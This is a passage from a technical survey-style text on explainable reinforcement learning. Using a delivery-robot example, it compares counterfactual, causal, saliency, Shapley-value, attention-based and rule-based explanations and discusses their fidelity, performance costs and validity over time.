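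An expected outcome need not be a reward. Bekkemoen describes a method by Yau and colleagues (2020) that estimates how often the agent will visit each state $x$ after an action, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,a,x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_t=x]\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_t=x]$ is 1 if the agent is in state $x$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the figure for "at the charging station" is high after the long route and near zero after the short one, the dispatcher learns that the robot is probably going to pass a charger. Yau and colleagues have to collect these figures while the agent learns, because they cannot recover them from its Q-values.

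Cruz and colleagues (2019) use a record of past interactions to estimate the probability of reaching the goal and the time it will take. For example, an explanation might be that the long route reaches the depot 95% of the time and takes nine minutes, while the short route reaches it 60% of the time and takes two minutes. This is easier to understand than a difference of 1.3 units of reward, but it suits only tasks with a clear goal.

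Answers to "why not" questions divide in the same way. A decision tree shows that the conditions for the short route do not hold, and an outcome method shows that the short route would end worse. Sometimes the robot could not have taken the short route at all, and the dispatcher needs to know that instead. When a person suggests an action, a method by Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), also in Bekkemoen's review, either explains that the agent cannot carry it out or contrasts its outcome with that of the agent's own choice.

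Finkelstein and colleagues (2021) answer "why not" questions by simplifying or otherwise altering the decision process to explain why the agent didn't do what a person expected. Suppose the dispatcher expected the robot to take the short route, and the robot would do so in a world without collisions. Then the expectation was reasonable for that world, and the risk of collisions explains the disagreement. This kind of explanation relies on the model of the environment, which most methods ignore.

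Interpretable agents have no tick under "what", which seems too strict for the next action. Anyone who can read the robot's rule knows which route it will take at the junction. Predicting the five actions after that is much harder, because the reader must also know how the barrier and the battery will change.

Summaries of important moments have the opposite strengths. They show what the agent does in a few situations, and viewers have to work out the general pattern themselves. Someone who sees the robot avoid a lowered barrier in three clips may learn the rule or conclude that the robot prefers the long route in the evening. Bekkemoen therefore recommends summaries when nobody needs a particular act justified.

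The best choice of clips depends on how viewers generalise. Huang and colleagues (2019) chose clips for viewers who work out the agent's reward from its behaviour. Lage and colleagues (2019) compared this with choosing clips for viewers who learn to imitate the agent, and found that neither approach suits every situation.

### Fixing the change or fixing the action

"What if" and "how to" both involve a state other than the present one. For a changed state $s'$, the answer to "what if" is $\pi(s')$, which takes one query to the agent. For a wanted action $a'$, the answer to "how to" is the nearest state in which the agent would take it:

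$$s^*=\arg\min_{s'}\ d(s,s')\quad\text{such that}\quad \pi(s')=a'.$$

The function $d$ measures how different two states are. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million states, so a program has to search for the answer unless the policy is a small tree.

Methods for supervised learning usually treat this as an optimisation problem. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a common pattern in which the loss is lower when an altered input produces the wanted output and stays close to the original, and a program searches for the input with the lowest loss. Their example is a person whose loan application an AI system has refused. The answer should tell the applicant what to change, but a bad one may ask for something unrealistic, or the applicant may make the change and be refused again.

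The phrase "what if" is also ambiguous. It can introduce a question about what the agent would do in a different situation ("What would the robot do if the barrier were up?") or about what would happen if the agent acted differently ("What would happen if the robot took the short route?"). Bekkemoen's category covers the first kind of question. Forecasts of outcomes answer the second, usually as part of a "why not" explanation. Bica and colleagues (2021), in a study he reviews, use "what if" in the second sense. They explain experts' decisions in recorded medical data by estimating the outcomes of different actions and how much weight the experts gave to each outcome.

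### Changes that take time

Changing an agent's state also changes what happens later. Suppose the dispatcher asks what the robot would have done if it had left the depot with a nearly empty battery. At the junction it would have taken the short route and met the lowered barrier. Its next actions would have depended on how long the barrier stayed down and how much charge the robot used while waiting. The policy gives the action at the junction, but predicting the whole trip also requires a simulator or a transition function. Since the barrier may rise at any time, the full answer is a range of possible trips with different probabilities.

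"How to" questions are harder to answer, because someone has to make the change. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that existing methods for agents ignore time and chance because they choose counterfactuals by comparing features, as methods for supervised learning do. She proposes five requirements. For each one, the table gives a suggestion that would fail it, using the example of a dispatcher who wants the robot to take the short route.

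| Requirement | What it asks | Suggestion that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the change produce the desired outcome? | Run the battery down to 25%. The robot would still take the long route. |
| Reachability | Can the agent get from its actual course to the changed state? | Let the battery drain to 20% while the robot stands on a charger. |
| Recency | Is the change close in time? | Have the robot leave an hour earlier, before the barrier came down. |
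| Plausibility | Is the changed state realistic? | Give the robot a barrier reading that is neither "up" nor "down", which no working sensor produces. |
| Certainty of outcome | Will the change work despite chance events? | Wait five minutes for a barrier that rises within that time only once in three attempts. |

The requirements can conflict with a ranking by features. A state with the barrier raised differs from the present one in one feature, so the search by Elashkin and Grumberg would count it as one step away. If the barrier rises with a probability of 0.2 in each minute, waiting could work after one minute but takes five on average. A request to the control room that always takes two minutes is therefore quicker on average. Gajcin points out that a state one uncertain action away can take longer to reach, on average, than one several reliable actions away. Two states can even have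 almost the same features without either leading to the other.

Gajcin also distinguishes forward from backward counterfactuals. A forward counterfactual is a state the agent can still reach. A backward counterfactual is a state it would be in now if it had acted differently or if chance had gone another way. "It would have taken the short route if it had arrived before the barrier came down" may explain the detour well, but the dispatcher can't act on it now. It could still help in planning tomorrow's deliveries.

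To find suitable states, Gajcin developed a method called RACCER. One version builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. It picks a promising state, tries every action there, and adds all the states that might result. It then scores the new states and passes the scores back towards the root, so that the search returns to the most promising branches. A full search five steps ahead would cover 32 action sequences with two available actions and 3.2 million with 20. Two other versions use evolutionary search instead.

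She tested RACCER on four simulated tasks, including highway driving and a farm, and on a bike-sharing system with five stations. Its explanations did better than those of existing methods on measures based on the requirements. They also helped users understand an agent better than a baseline method's explanations did. But RACCER struggled with the large number of possible actions in the bike-sharing task.

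The thesis also covers a question that Bekkemoen's list leaves out. A semifactual explanation is a statement that the outcome would be the same even if something were different, such as "It would take the long route even with the battery at 30%." In Gajcin's farming example, someone asks why the fruit is not heavier. Possible answers include "More rain would not have helped," which is about a past condition the farmer could not control, and "more watering will not help," which is about something the farmer may have been about to do. A good semifactual also has to be unexpected and make a strong argument. For example, the robot would take the long route at 59% charge as well as at 60%, but there would be no point in telling the dispatcher this.

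### Causal models

The robot's decision tree cites the barrier, and its reward chart cites damage, but neither shows how the two are related. A structural causal model can, because it gives each variable an equation that depends on its direct causes. An equation for the expected number of collisions $k$ might be

$$k=\begin{cases}0.2 & \text{long route}\\ 1.0 & \text{short route, barrier down}\\ 0.1 & \text{short route, barrier up.}\end{cases}$$

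To answer "why not the short route?", a program changes the route in the equation and leaves the barrier down. Expected collisions rise from 0.2 to 1.0. If the program also raises the barrier, they fall to 0.1. The dispatcher learns that the short route is dangerous because the barrier is down, and not because of something else, such as its sharp corners.

Bekkemoen describes one such method, the action influence model of Madumal and colleagues (2020), which adds actions to a causal model. The researchers draw the graph of causes and effects beforehand, and the method learns the effects of the actions while the agent trains. It then uses the graph to construct hypothetical scenarios and answer "why" and "why not" questions. Bekkemoen also recommends it for counterfactual questions.

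The need to draw the graph first is a serious limitation. If nobody draws an arrow from the barrier to collisions, the equation can only give an average for the short route, and the explanation will never mention the barrier. The graph also describes how actions affect the world, not how the agent chooses. The equation above shows that the short route is safe when the barrier is up, but to conclude that the robot would take it, we have to check the policy or assume that the robot acts on the same considerations.

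*CausalXRL* (2026) uses reasoning over causal graphs to explain decisions at several levels. Its evaluation combines case studies with measurements of how faithful the explanations are, which address whether an explanation that is correct about the world is also correct about the agent.

### What a tick is worth

A tick means that some methods in a group, but not necessarily all, produce a certain type of answer. For instance, whether a surrogate can answer "why not" depends on its form. Gajcin and Dusparic describe work by Coppens and colleagues (2019), who trained a tree to imitate an agent that plays a Mario game. Each branching point in the tree depends on many features at once. A deeper tree earned more reward, but its decision paths were longer and harder to understand. Trees get the same ticks in the mapping whether or not people can follow them.

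An answer can also fit the question but be wrong. Ehsan and colleagues (2018) collected people's explanations of actions in a game and trained a program to produce similar sentences for an agent. Bekkemoen classes the method as a post hoc written justification, but warns that the sentences reflect how a person would explain the situation and may not match the agent's own reasoning. Forecasts can be wrong too, as Ruggeri and colleagues found for actions their taxi had rejected.

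Combining two methods does not always answer all the questions that each is meant to answer. Anderson and colleagues (2019) found that saliency maps and reward charts complement each other and that different situations call for different explanations. Huber and colleagues (2021) combined saliency maps with highlight clips, which in principle should answer "why" as well as "how" and "what", but in most situations the maps did not significantly improve people's understanding. This may be because viewers have little time to study a map while a clip is playing, but the result may also depend on the task.

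People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it. In Gajcin's study of semifactuals, users rated the explanations highly but did not understand the agent significantly better than with a baseline method. Results for explanations of future rewards are more encouraging. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) reports two user surveys in which people preferred explanations that set out the agent's future over time. In the second, these explanations also helped people more in identifying the agent's goal. The question "What is it trying to achieve?" is close to "why" but has no column of its own in the mapping.

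### Other ways to divide the field

The model by Madumal and colleagues shows how much a classification depends on its purpose. Bekkemoen groups it with surrogates because it offers a simpler account of the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic group it with contrastive explanations, next to methods that compare the outcomes of two actions, and consider it suitable for all audiences. Both classifications are reasonable, since Bekkemoen's is more useful to a developer who wants to know how the method works, while a dispatcher with a "why not" question will prefer Gajcin and Dusparic's.

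*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by the part of reinforcement learning they explain. One class covers the features that influence an action, another the learning process and the decision problem, and a third the long-term behaviour of the policy. The second class includes training, which none of the six questions is directly about. If the robot avoids the short route because of two collisions early in its training, the current policy may contain no recognisable trace of them.

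Bekkemoen mentions a method by Gottesman and colleagues (2020) that can help with such questions. It estimates how a policy would change if a single recorded transition counted slightly more. They designed it so that experts could check the evidence behind a policy evaluation, but it could also show a developer which experiences matter most. Bekkemoen objects that the classes in the scheme of Milani and colleagues are too broad. One class contains written justifications, attention modules that require a special network, and saliency methods that work on a finished agent, although these have quite different requirements.

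*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna et al., 2022) divides explanations more simply into reactive ones, which concern the immediate decision, and proactive ones, which concern its long-term consequences. The distinction makes it easy to spot a method that ignores the future, but the boundary is hard to draw. Krajna and colleagues classify reward decomposition as reactive, while Bekkemoen marks it as explaining consequences. Each part of a decomposed Q-value is a forecast of future reward, which supports Bekkemoen's classification. But a chart of these parts compares actions available now and does not show when anything will happen, so it can look like an explanation of the immediate decision.

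Saulières sorts methods both by what they explain and by how they explain it. Separating the two lets an analyst see, for example, that both a tree and a set of video clips can explain a policy. The category for sequences of interactions is useful because a dispatcher reviewing a failed delivery often wants an explanation of ten minutes of driving. Bekkemoen's "why" question is about one specific action, and answering it separately for each action in those ten minutes may not explain what went wrong.

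Explanations can also be divided by how much work they leave to the reader. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed methods published between 2017 and 2025 and found two main strategies. Constructive methods state an explanation explicitly, while supportive methods provide visual or textual cues from which users must infer the agent's reasoning. The sentence "I took the long route because the barrier is down" is constructive and a bright patch over the barrier is supportive, although both have a tick under "why". Their framework also includes explanations of the agent's confidence, alongside reasons and counterfactuals. A person deciding whether to overrule the robot may care most about how sure it is, which the six questions do not cover.

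*BXRL* (2026) changes the object of the question. Instead of a single action, the user asks about a pattern of behaviour and defines it with a measure, which is any function that assigns a number to a policy:

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and the question becomes why $m(\pi)$ is high for this agent. Questions about single actions are a special case. For the robot at the junction, we can define $m(\pi)$ as the probability of the long route minus the probability of the short one. Its value is 1, and asking why it is so high means asking why the robot prefers the long route.

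A measure can capture behaviour that no single decision reveals. Suppose the robot ends a third of its shifts with less than 10% charge. Each choice of route may look sensible on its own, and a saliency map or a decision tree could explain each one correctly, but the dispatcher would still not know why the battery is so often nearly empty.

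## Whether explanations are true of the agent, and what they cost in performance

An explanation can answer the right question and still be false. Fidelity is how often an explanation predicts the agent's action, while faithfulness is whether it reflects the process that produced the action. Bekkemoen finds that the literature doesn't clearly distinguish the two terms, but the difference matters in practice.

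Suppose a warning lamp at the delivery robot's junction lights up whenever the barrier comes down. The robot's policy uses the barrier and ignores the lamp. An analyst trains a surrogate on a month of recorded trips, and the surrogate learns to take the long route when the lamp is lit and the battery is above 20%. It predicts every recorded action, so its fidelity on the record is 100%, but it gives the wrong reason. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the record, because the lamp was lit every time the barrier was down and at no other time. To find it, the analyst has to switch off the lamp while the barrier is down and watch which way the robot goes. If nobody runs this test and the bulb later fails while the barrier is down, the dispatcher will expect the short route and the robot will take the long one.

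A fidelity percentage can also mislead, because it treats all disagreements with the agent alike, even though some reduce the reward more than others. When Terra and colleagues turned their written explanations into rules, one set matched 88% of the agent's actions in mountain car, but only 63% when each type of action had equal weight, because the rules did worse on the rarer actions. In the antenna task, where the agent earned a reward of 11.08, rules that matched 70% of its actions earned 10.88, while rules that matched 80% earned only 10.10.

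### Testing saliency maps

If someone destroys what a network has learned, an explanation of that network ought to change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests of this idea on saliency maps for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise the wrong answers, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

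When the network's weights were randomised, plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did those of GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map however many weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. A viewer who sees a crisp outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognises birds by that outline, but a network with random weights would produce almost the same map.

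After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients image, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer had any relation to the original. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so dark areas score close to zero whatever the network computes, and the outline remains. This is less of a concern for Lin and colleagues, who applied the method to a few named predictions, because their users read signed numbers instead of judging a picture by eye.

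Later work has qualified the verdict on guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the test, and finds that guided and plain backpropagation do equally well in a modified version of the test that uses custom tasks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original test to an image classifier with built-in explanations, and finds that its maps change greatly when the weights are random. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about what the network does with a bright region.

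That risk is greater with agents, because people use saliency maps of single frames to explain whole strategies. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty claims offered explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental support. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

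Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games whose internal state they could edit. The first concerned Breakout, where players knock out bricks with a ball. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight the area around it, so many people have concluded that the agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. It faded when the tunnel moved left and grew when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original highlighting.

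In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map varied over time in nearly the same way under each change. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, which few people would have guessed. It did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would reduce its reward.

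The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because these looked brighter to the researchers. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance correlated only weakly and inconsistently with its brightness. Moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues studied only two games and agents trained with one algorithm, so their results do not refute every claim based on a saliency map. They recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment. Greydanus and colleagues did this when their maps of Ms. Pac-Man led them to check the reward. Atrey and colleagues' results therefore weaken the case for post hoc explanation when an auditor receives only a map, but not the case for methods such as Elashkin and Grumberg's search, which changes the state and records what the agent does.

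### What a Shapley value explains

SHAP scores features with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. If $F$ is the set of features and $v(C)$ is the prediction from the features in $C$ alone, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

This is the average change in the prediction when someone learns feature $i$, taken over every order in which they could learn the features.

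Suppose the barrier is down on half of the robot's visits to the junction and, independently, the battery is above 20% on four-fifths of them. Someone who knows neither fact gives the long route a probability of 0.4. Learning only that the barrier is down raises this to 0.8, learning only that the battery is above 20% raises it to 0.5, and learning both raises it to 1. The barrier adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.45. The battery adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.15. The two averages sum to 0.6, the full rise from 0.4 to 1.

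If the barrier were down on nine visits out of ten, the same calculation would give 0.09 for the barrier and 0.19 for the battery. The battery would now seem more important, even though the robot's rule would be the same, because a Shapley value describes a policy together with the situations the robot usually meets.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) found that what such scores mean for an agent depends on which quantity the analyst divides among the features. Some earlier studies had divided the agent's estimate of future reward. In a small grid world where the best move is always north, the average value of moving north is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the estimate to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a score of −0.5. The agent would still go north, and earn the same reward, without knowing its row.

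The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted reward is zero in every position and every square gets a score of zero. Even the two squares that reveal a line the player must block score zero, although the agent might lose if it could not see them. The calculation leaves out this risk because it assumes that the agent will go on playing with full information.

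Dividing the probability of an action among features, as in the robot example, explains the agent's decision but not how well the agent performs. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign, even though left and right are equally good. The sign deserves a high score as a reason for turning left, but the agent would perform just as well without it. They therefore propose calculating separately how much the agent's performance depends on each feature.

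They also criticise earlier studies for using the SHAP software, which treats features as independent. With the warning lamp as a feature, the software would include junctions where the lamp is lit and the barrier is up, although none exist. Their alternative uses only combinations of feature values that the agent meets. But because the lamp and the barrier always agree, learning about either one changes the prediction by the same amount, so the two split the credit equally even though the policy ignores the lamp.

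*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops the analysis into one framework with separate explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The other obstacle has been computation, because an exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces an approximate method that can also learn from data gathered under a different policy. These advances strengthen the case for post hoc explanations, provided that the analyst tells the user which quantity the scores divide among the features.

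### The dispute over attention

The agent uses attention weights when it decides, so attention seems to avoid the problems of post hoc maps. Bekkemoen therefore says fidelity is less of a worry for built-in methods, but researchers who study language have disputed this for attention since 2019.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts and answer questions, and compared the attention on each word with other measures of its importance. For film reviews, attention and gradients scored about 0.37, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They also searched for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but attention to "was" gave practically the same result. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can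 be the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures but rejected their argument from alternative weights. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parts and inserted new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one.

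They also checked whether these tasks needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, a network scored 0.964 with learned attention and 0.960 with equal weights on every word. Altering attention in such a task proves little, since the network hardly needs it. In another test, they gave fixed weights to a simpler network that reads each word without its neighbours. For recognising diabetes in hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original attention weights, 0.503 with weights from a network they had trained to attend elsewhere, and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. In a similar task on anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

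The dispute continues. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful scores for each input, since saliency methods exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the dispute as unlikely to be resolved soon.

Jain and Wallace found that agreement between attention and gradients rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 for film reviews when their network processed each word separately before applying attention. Attention is a better guide when each position still contains only its own information. Mott and colleagues' agent resembles the less favourable case, because its vision network mixes information across cells and frames before the attention step.

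This weakens the case for attention maps, but not for built-in explanations in general. An agent that adds up separate forecasts for delay and damage chooses by those numbers, so they accurately explain its decision even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

### Explanations that sound human

Written justifications are the easiest explanations to read, but they are among the hardest to trust. One example is the program by Ehsan and colleagues, which learned from people's explanations of actions in a game. Bekkemoen calls the results of such methods rationalisations.

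This is unavoidable because the program turns a state and an action into a sentence without any information about the policy. Suppose one robot takes the long route because the barrier is down, and another because its training left it with a habit of turning left. In the same state, both would get the same sentence, perhaps "I'm going round because the way ahead is closed." Replacing the weights of the robot's network with random ones would not change the sentence either, as long as the robot happened to turn the same way, so by the standard of Adebayo and colleagues, the explanation does not depend on the model.

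Such text can still help a bystander follow what a robot is doing. It is unsuitable as evidence in an accident inquiry, where a fluent but false explanation could do more harm than no explanation. Terra and colleagues cite research in which people preferred text to graphics, whatever their expertise, but also relied on it too much. Analysts who write their own explanations can at least check them against the agent's recorded behaviour.

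Comparing maps with human behaviour raises a similar problem. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) compared its agents' attention with the eye movements of human players. Overall, all the designs tested matched those eye movements better than chance, and none was clearly the best. A close match would make a map more convincing to people, but an accurate map of an agent that relies on the score display should look nothing like a person's gaze.

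### The price of a built-in explanation

Bekkemoen counts it as a drawback of post hoc methods that they cannot improve an agent's training, which implies that built-in methods can. The obvious example is the attention agent of Mott and colleagues, though the size of its advantage depends on the baseline and the type of average. Its median score was well above a standard network's, but its mean was only 11% higher, at 1,649% of a human player's score compared with 1,480%. A second baseline, which had a memory as the attention agent does, had a median of 45%, about a ninth of the attention agent's.

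The kind of attention also affected performance. In seven games, Mott and colleagues compared their agent with two variants whose attention did not depend on the agent's memory. The full agent had a median score of 541%, and each variant had about 275%. The full agent did better in six games and clearly worse in Seaquest.

Nikulin and colleagues obtained less encouraging results for several other designs. They trained five agents of each kind on six games and tested every agent more than 8,000 times. The table gives the average scores. Sparse FLS and Dense FLS are their own designs, and the other two attention designs are adapted from earlier work.

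| Design | BeamRider | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 6,949 | 618 | 3,808 | 4,874 | 1,920 | 3,867 |
| DAQN | 701 | 601 | 2,182 | 3,111 | 1,453 | 2,096 |
| RS-PPO | 583 | 605 | 3,851 | 3,943 | 1,670 | 2,562 |
| Sparse FLS | 6,634 | 624 | 5,094 | 5,421 | 2,440 | 9,359 |
| Dense FLS | 866 | 532 | 2,114 | 4,977 | 1,368 | 1,549 |

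In BeamRider, three of the four attention designs scored around 90% lower than the standard network. The fourth, Sparse FLS, roughly matched the standard network there and beat it in several other games, although its Space Invaders scores varied so widely that their average is not very informative. Sparse FLS produced coarse attention maps, while Dense FLS produced much sharper maps, and so clearer explanations, but usually scored lower.

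Part of the loss comes from summing information across the whole screen, which discards the positions of objects. When Nikulin and colleagues added this step to Sparse FLS, its BeamRider score fell from 6,634 to 3,356. Mott and colleagues also sum across the screen, but they first add a position code to each cell, which may be why their agent did not have a similar loss. Summing cannot explain all of the loss, because RS-PPO does not use it and had the lowest BeamRider score of all.

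Researchers who propose a method also choose the baselines they compare it with. Nikulin and colleagues trained RS-PPO with a different algorithm from the one its inventors had used, and removed the memory from the design behind DAQN. These changes made the comparison more uniform but may have put both designs at a disadvantage. Mott and colleagues also selected their own baselines. The two studies show that attention doesn't have to reduce performance, but they don't show that building in explanations generally improves it. Post hoc methods still have an advantage in performance because they leave a good agent unchanged.

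### The price of a readable policy

Beechey and colleagues focus on post hoc methods because, they say, replacing a network with a model such as a decision tree often limits what the agent can represent. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must perform worse when the features are meaningful. Evidence from agents supports Beechey and colleagues on some tasks and Rudin on others.

On cart pole, the readable tree of Silva and colleagues did almost as well as the soft tree it was converted from, but on lunar lander it did far worse. In the main comparison by Terra and colleagues (2026), their rules matched only 41% of the agent's actions on lunar lander and earned a negative reward on average. Both results concern policies that imitate or simplify another policy. A tree trained in its final form might do better, so these failures weaken the case for conversion more than the case for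 readable policies in general.

Rules did better on the antenna task. The rules that earned 10.88 reached 98% of the agent's reward with about 17 conditions, which an engineer could check one by one. An operator might well accept a 2% loss in return for rules that can be corrected by hand. But even the worst rules in the comparison earned 9.94, so mistakes may have little effect on reward in this task.

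Policy size explains much of the disagreement. A developer can often preserve performance by letting the policy grow, but this makes it harder to read, as with the trees for the running robot and the pothole road. Comparisons obscure this trade-off when they report only reward or treat every tree as readable.

The strongest evidence for readable policies comes from tasks with few features and short solutions, where an owner may get an exact explanation with almost no loss of reward. For larger tasks, the owner can train a readable policy small enough for its intended readers and measure how much less reward it gets than a neural network.

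## Why an explanation expires when the agent or its world changes

An explanation can pass every test when an analyst makes it and be wrong a month later, because developers have trained the agent further or the agent now works under different conditions. Bekkemoen's list of properties for judging explanations includes fidelity, completeness and sparsity, but not how long an explanation stays true. An explanation's validity period is the time, or the number of policy updates, during which it describes the agent accurately enough to serve its purpose.

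For an explanation that predicts actions, such as a rule or a surrogate, we can write its match with the agent at time $t$ as

$$m_t(E)=\sum_s d_t(s)\,\mathbf{1}[E(s)=\pi_t(s)].$$

Here $E(s)$ is the action the explanation predicts in state $s$, $\pi_t$ is the current policy, and $d_t(s)$ is the share of the agent's decisions that occur in that state. The validity period ends when $m_t$ first falls below the level the purpose requires.

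Suppose a dispatcher has a printed copy of the delivery robot's rule, and the developers retrain the robot every week. The printout matches 100% of the robot's decisions in the first week, then 98%, 93% and 85% over the next three weeks. Someone who only wants to keep the right corridor clear may accept 90% and use the printout for three weeks, while an auditor who needs 99% can use it only for the first week.

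Other explanations need a different comparison. For example, checking a forecast that the short route takes two minutes requires timing actual trips. Any reasons an explanation gives also need a test of faithfulness, which checks whether they reflect how the agent actually made its decision.

### Past acts and future ones

An explanation depends on the agent and its world staying as they are only if it predicts future behavior. If the statement "On Monday the robot took the long route because the barrier was down and its battery was above 20%" is true, later changes to the robot won't make it false. The statement "The robot takes the long route whenever the barrier is down and its battery is above 20%" also covers future visits, so the next update can make it false. Bekkemoen's question "What did it do, or what will it do?" covers both past and future behavior. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021),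 in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, similarly observe that a sequence of state changes can support an explanation either by looking back or by predicting what comes next.

In practice, people use explanations of past decisions to predict future ones. A dispatcher who hears why the robot took the long route on Monday will probably expect it to do the same on Friday. The explanation is still true of Monday, but the forecast drawn from it is valid only for a limited time.

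The opposite mistake is to explain a past act with the present policy. Georgiades (2026) argues in *IoXT*, a proposal for making networks of sensors, models and machines explainable, that a system's current state may not explain its past behavior once a model has been retrained or a sensor recalibrated. Suppose the robot hits the barrier on Monday, the developers retrain it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday an investigator maps the states in which it would take the short route. The map will accurately describe the retrained policy, but the old policy was controlling the robot when it hit the barrier.

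Georgiades treats the timestamp as part of the explanation. If a system never recorded which version of the model made a decision, nobody can later be certain which one did. A true explanation of a past decision stays true, but the evidence needed to produce it can disappear.

### What makes the match fall

Further training is the most obvious reason an explanation expires. An update to a table of Q-values changes one entry, but in a neural network all states share the same weights, so an update based on what happened at the junction can also change what the robot does in a distant corridor. An explanation may therefore expire even for a part of the task that nobody meant to change.

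An update doesn't always make earlier explanations expire. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, point out that updating an agent with human feedback can leave its policy unchanged or even make it worse, for instance because the reward is badly specified, people's preferences conflict or there is too little data. If the policy is unchanged, explanations of the old version still describe it. But policies are hard to read, so users who are told only that an agent was updated can't tell whether its policy improved, got worse or stayed the same.

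A change in the environment can end an explanation's validity period even if the agent's weights stay the same. Suppose a surrogate predicts the robot's action correctly 99% of the time when the battery is above 40%, and 60% of the time when it is lower. In summer, the battery is above 40% for 95% of the robot's decisions, so the surrogate is right about 97% of the time. In winter, the cold drains the battery and that share falls to half, so the surrogate is right about 80% of the time. Only $d_t$ differs between the two seasons. Bekkemoen counts this among the problems that explanation methods for agents face beyond those of supervised learning, since a shift in the starting states or the transition function can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

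Winter also brings the robot into states that no analyst has sampled. Frost, Watkins and Weiner (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories*, warn that even the most informative recordings from training may reveal little about how an agent behaves outside its training conditions. Their method guides the agent into more diverse situations and shows people what it does there. An explanation that fails in a new state was never known to hold there. The surrogate that relied on the warning lamp at the junction, for example, was wrong from the start, and the failed bulb only exposed the mistake.

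A changed reward works differently, because it doesn't affect a trained agent until someone retrains it. Suppose customers start fining the company for late deliveries, and the designers triple the weight of delay. The long route's delay term goes from −2.5 to −7.5 and the short route's from −1.0 to −3.0. If the robot's behavior after the junction stays the same, the long route is now worth 0.3 and the short route 2.0. The robot still takes the long route, because it learned its values from the old reward. Its chart still shows those values, 5.3 against 4.0, which accurately describe the robot but no longer reflect what its owner wants.

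Hidden memory can defeat an explanation within a single shift. Some agents carry an internal memory $h$ from one step to the next, so their action depends on $h$ as well as on the current observation $o$:

$$a_t=\pi(o_t,h_t).$$

If the robot found a lorry blocking the short route five minutes ago and its memory still holds some trace of it, the robot may take the long route even though the barrier is up. This contradicts a rule that an analyst fitted to observations alone. The policy has not changed, and the rule works again the next morning, when the memory is blank.

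An explainer can reduce this problem if it has access to the agent's memory. Bekkemoen describes a driving system by Kim and colleagues (2018) whose policy is a network with a memory. A separate attention network receives the contents of that memory and features of the scene, and computes which of them matter. Another network then generates a sentence explaining why the car is, for example, slowing down.

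### New tyres

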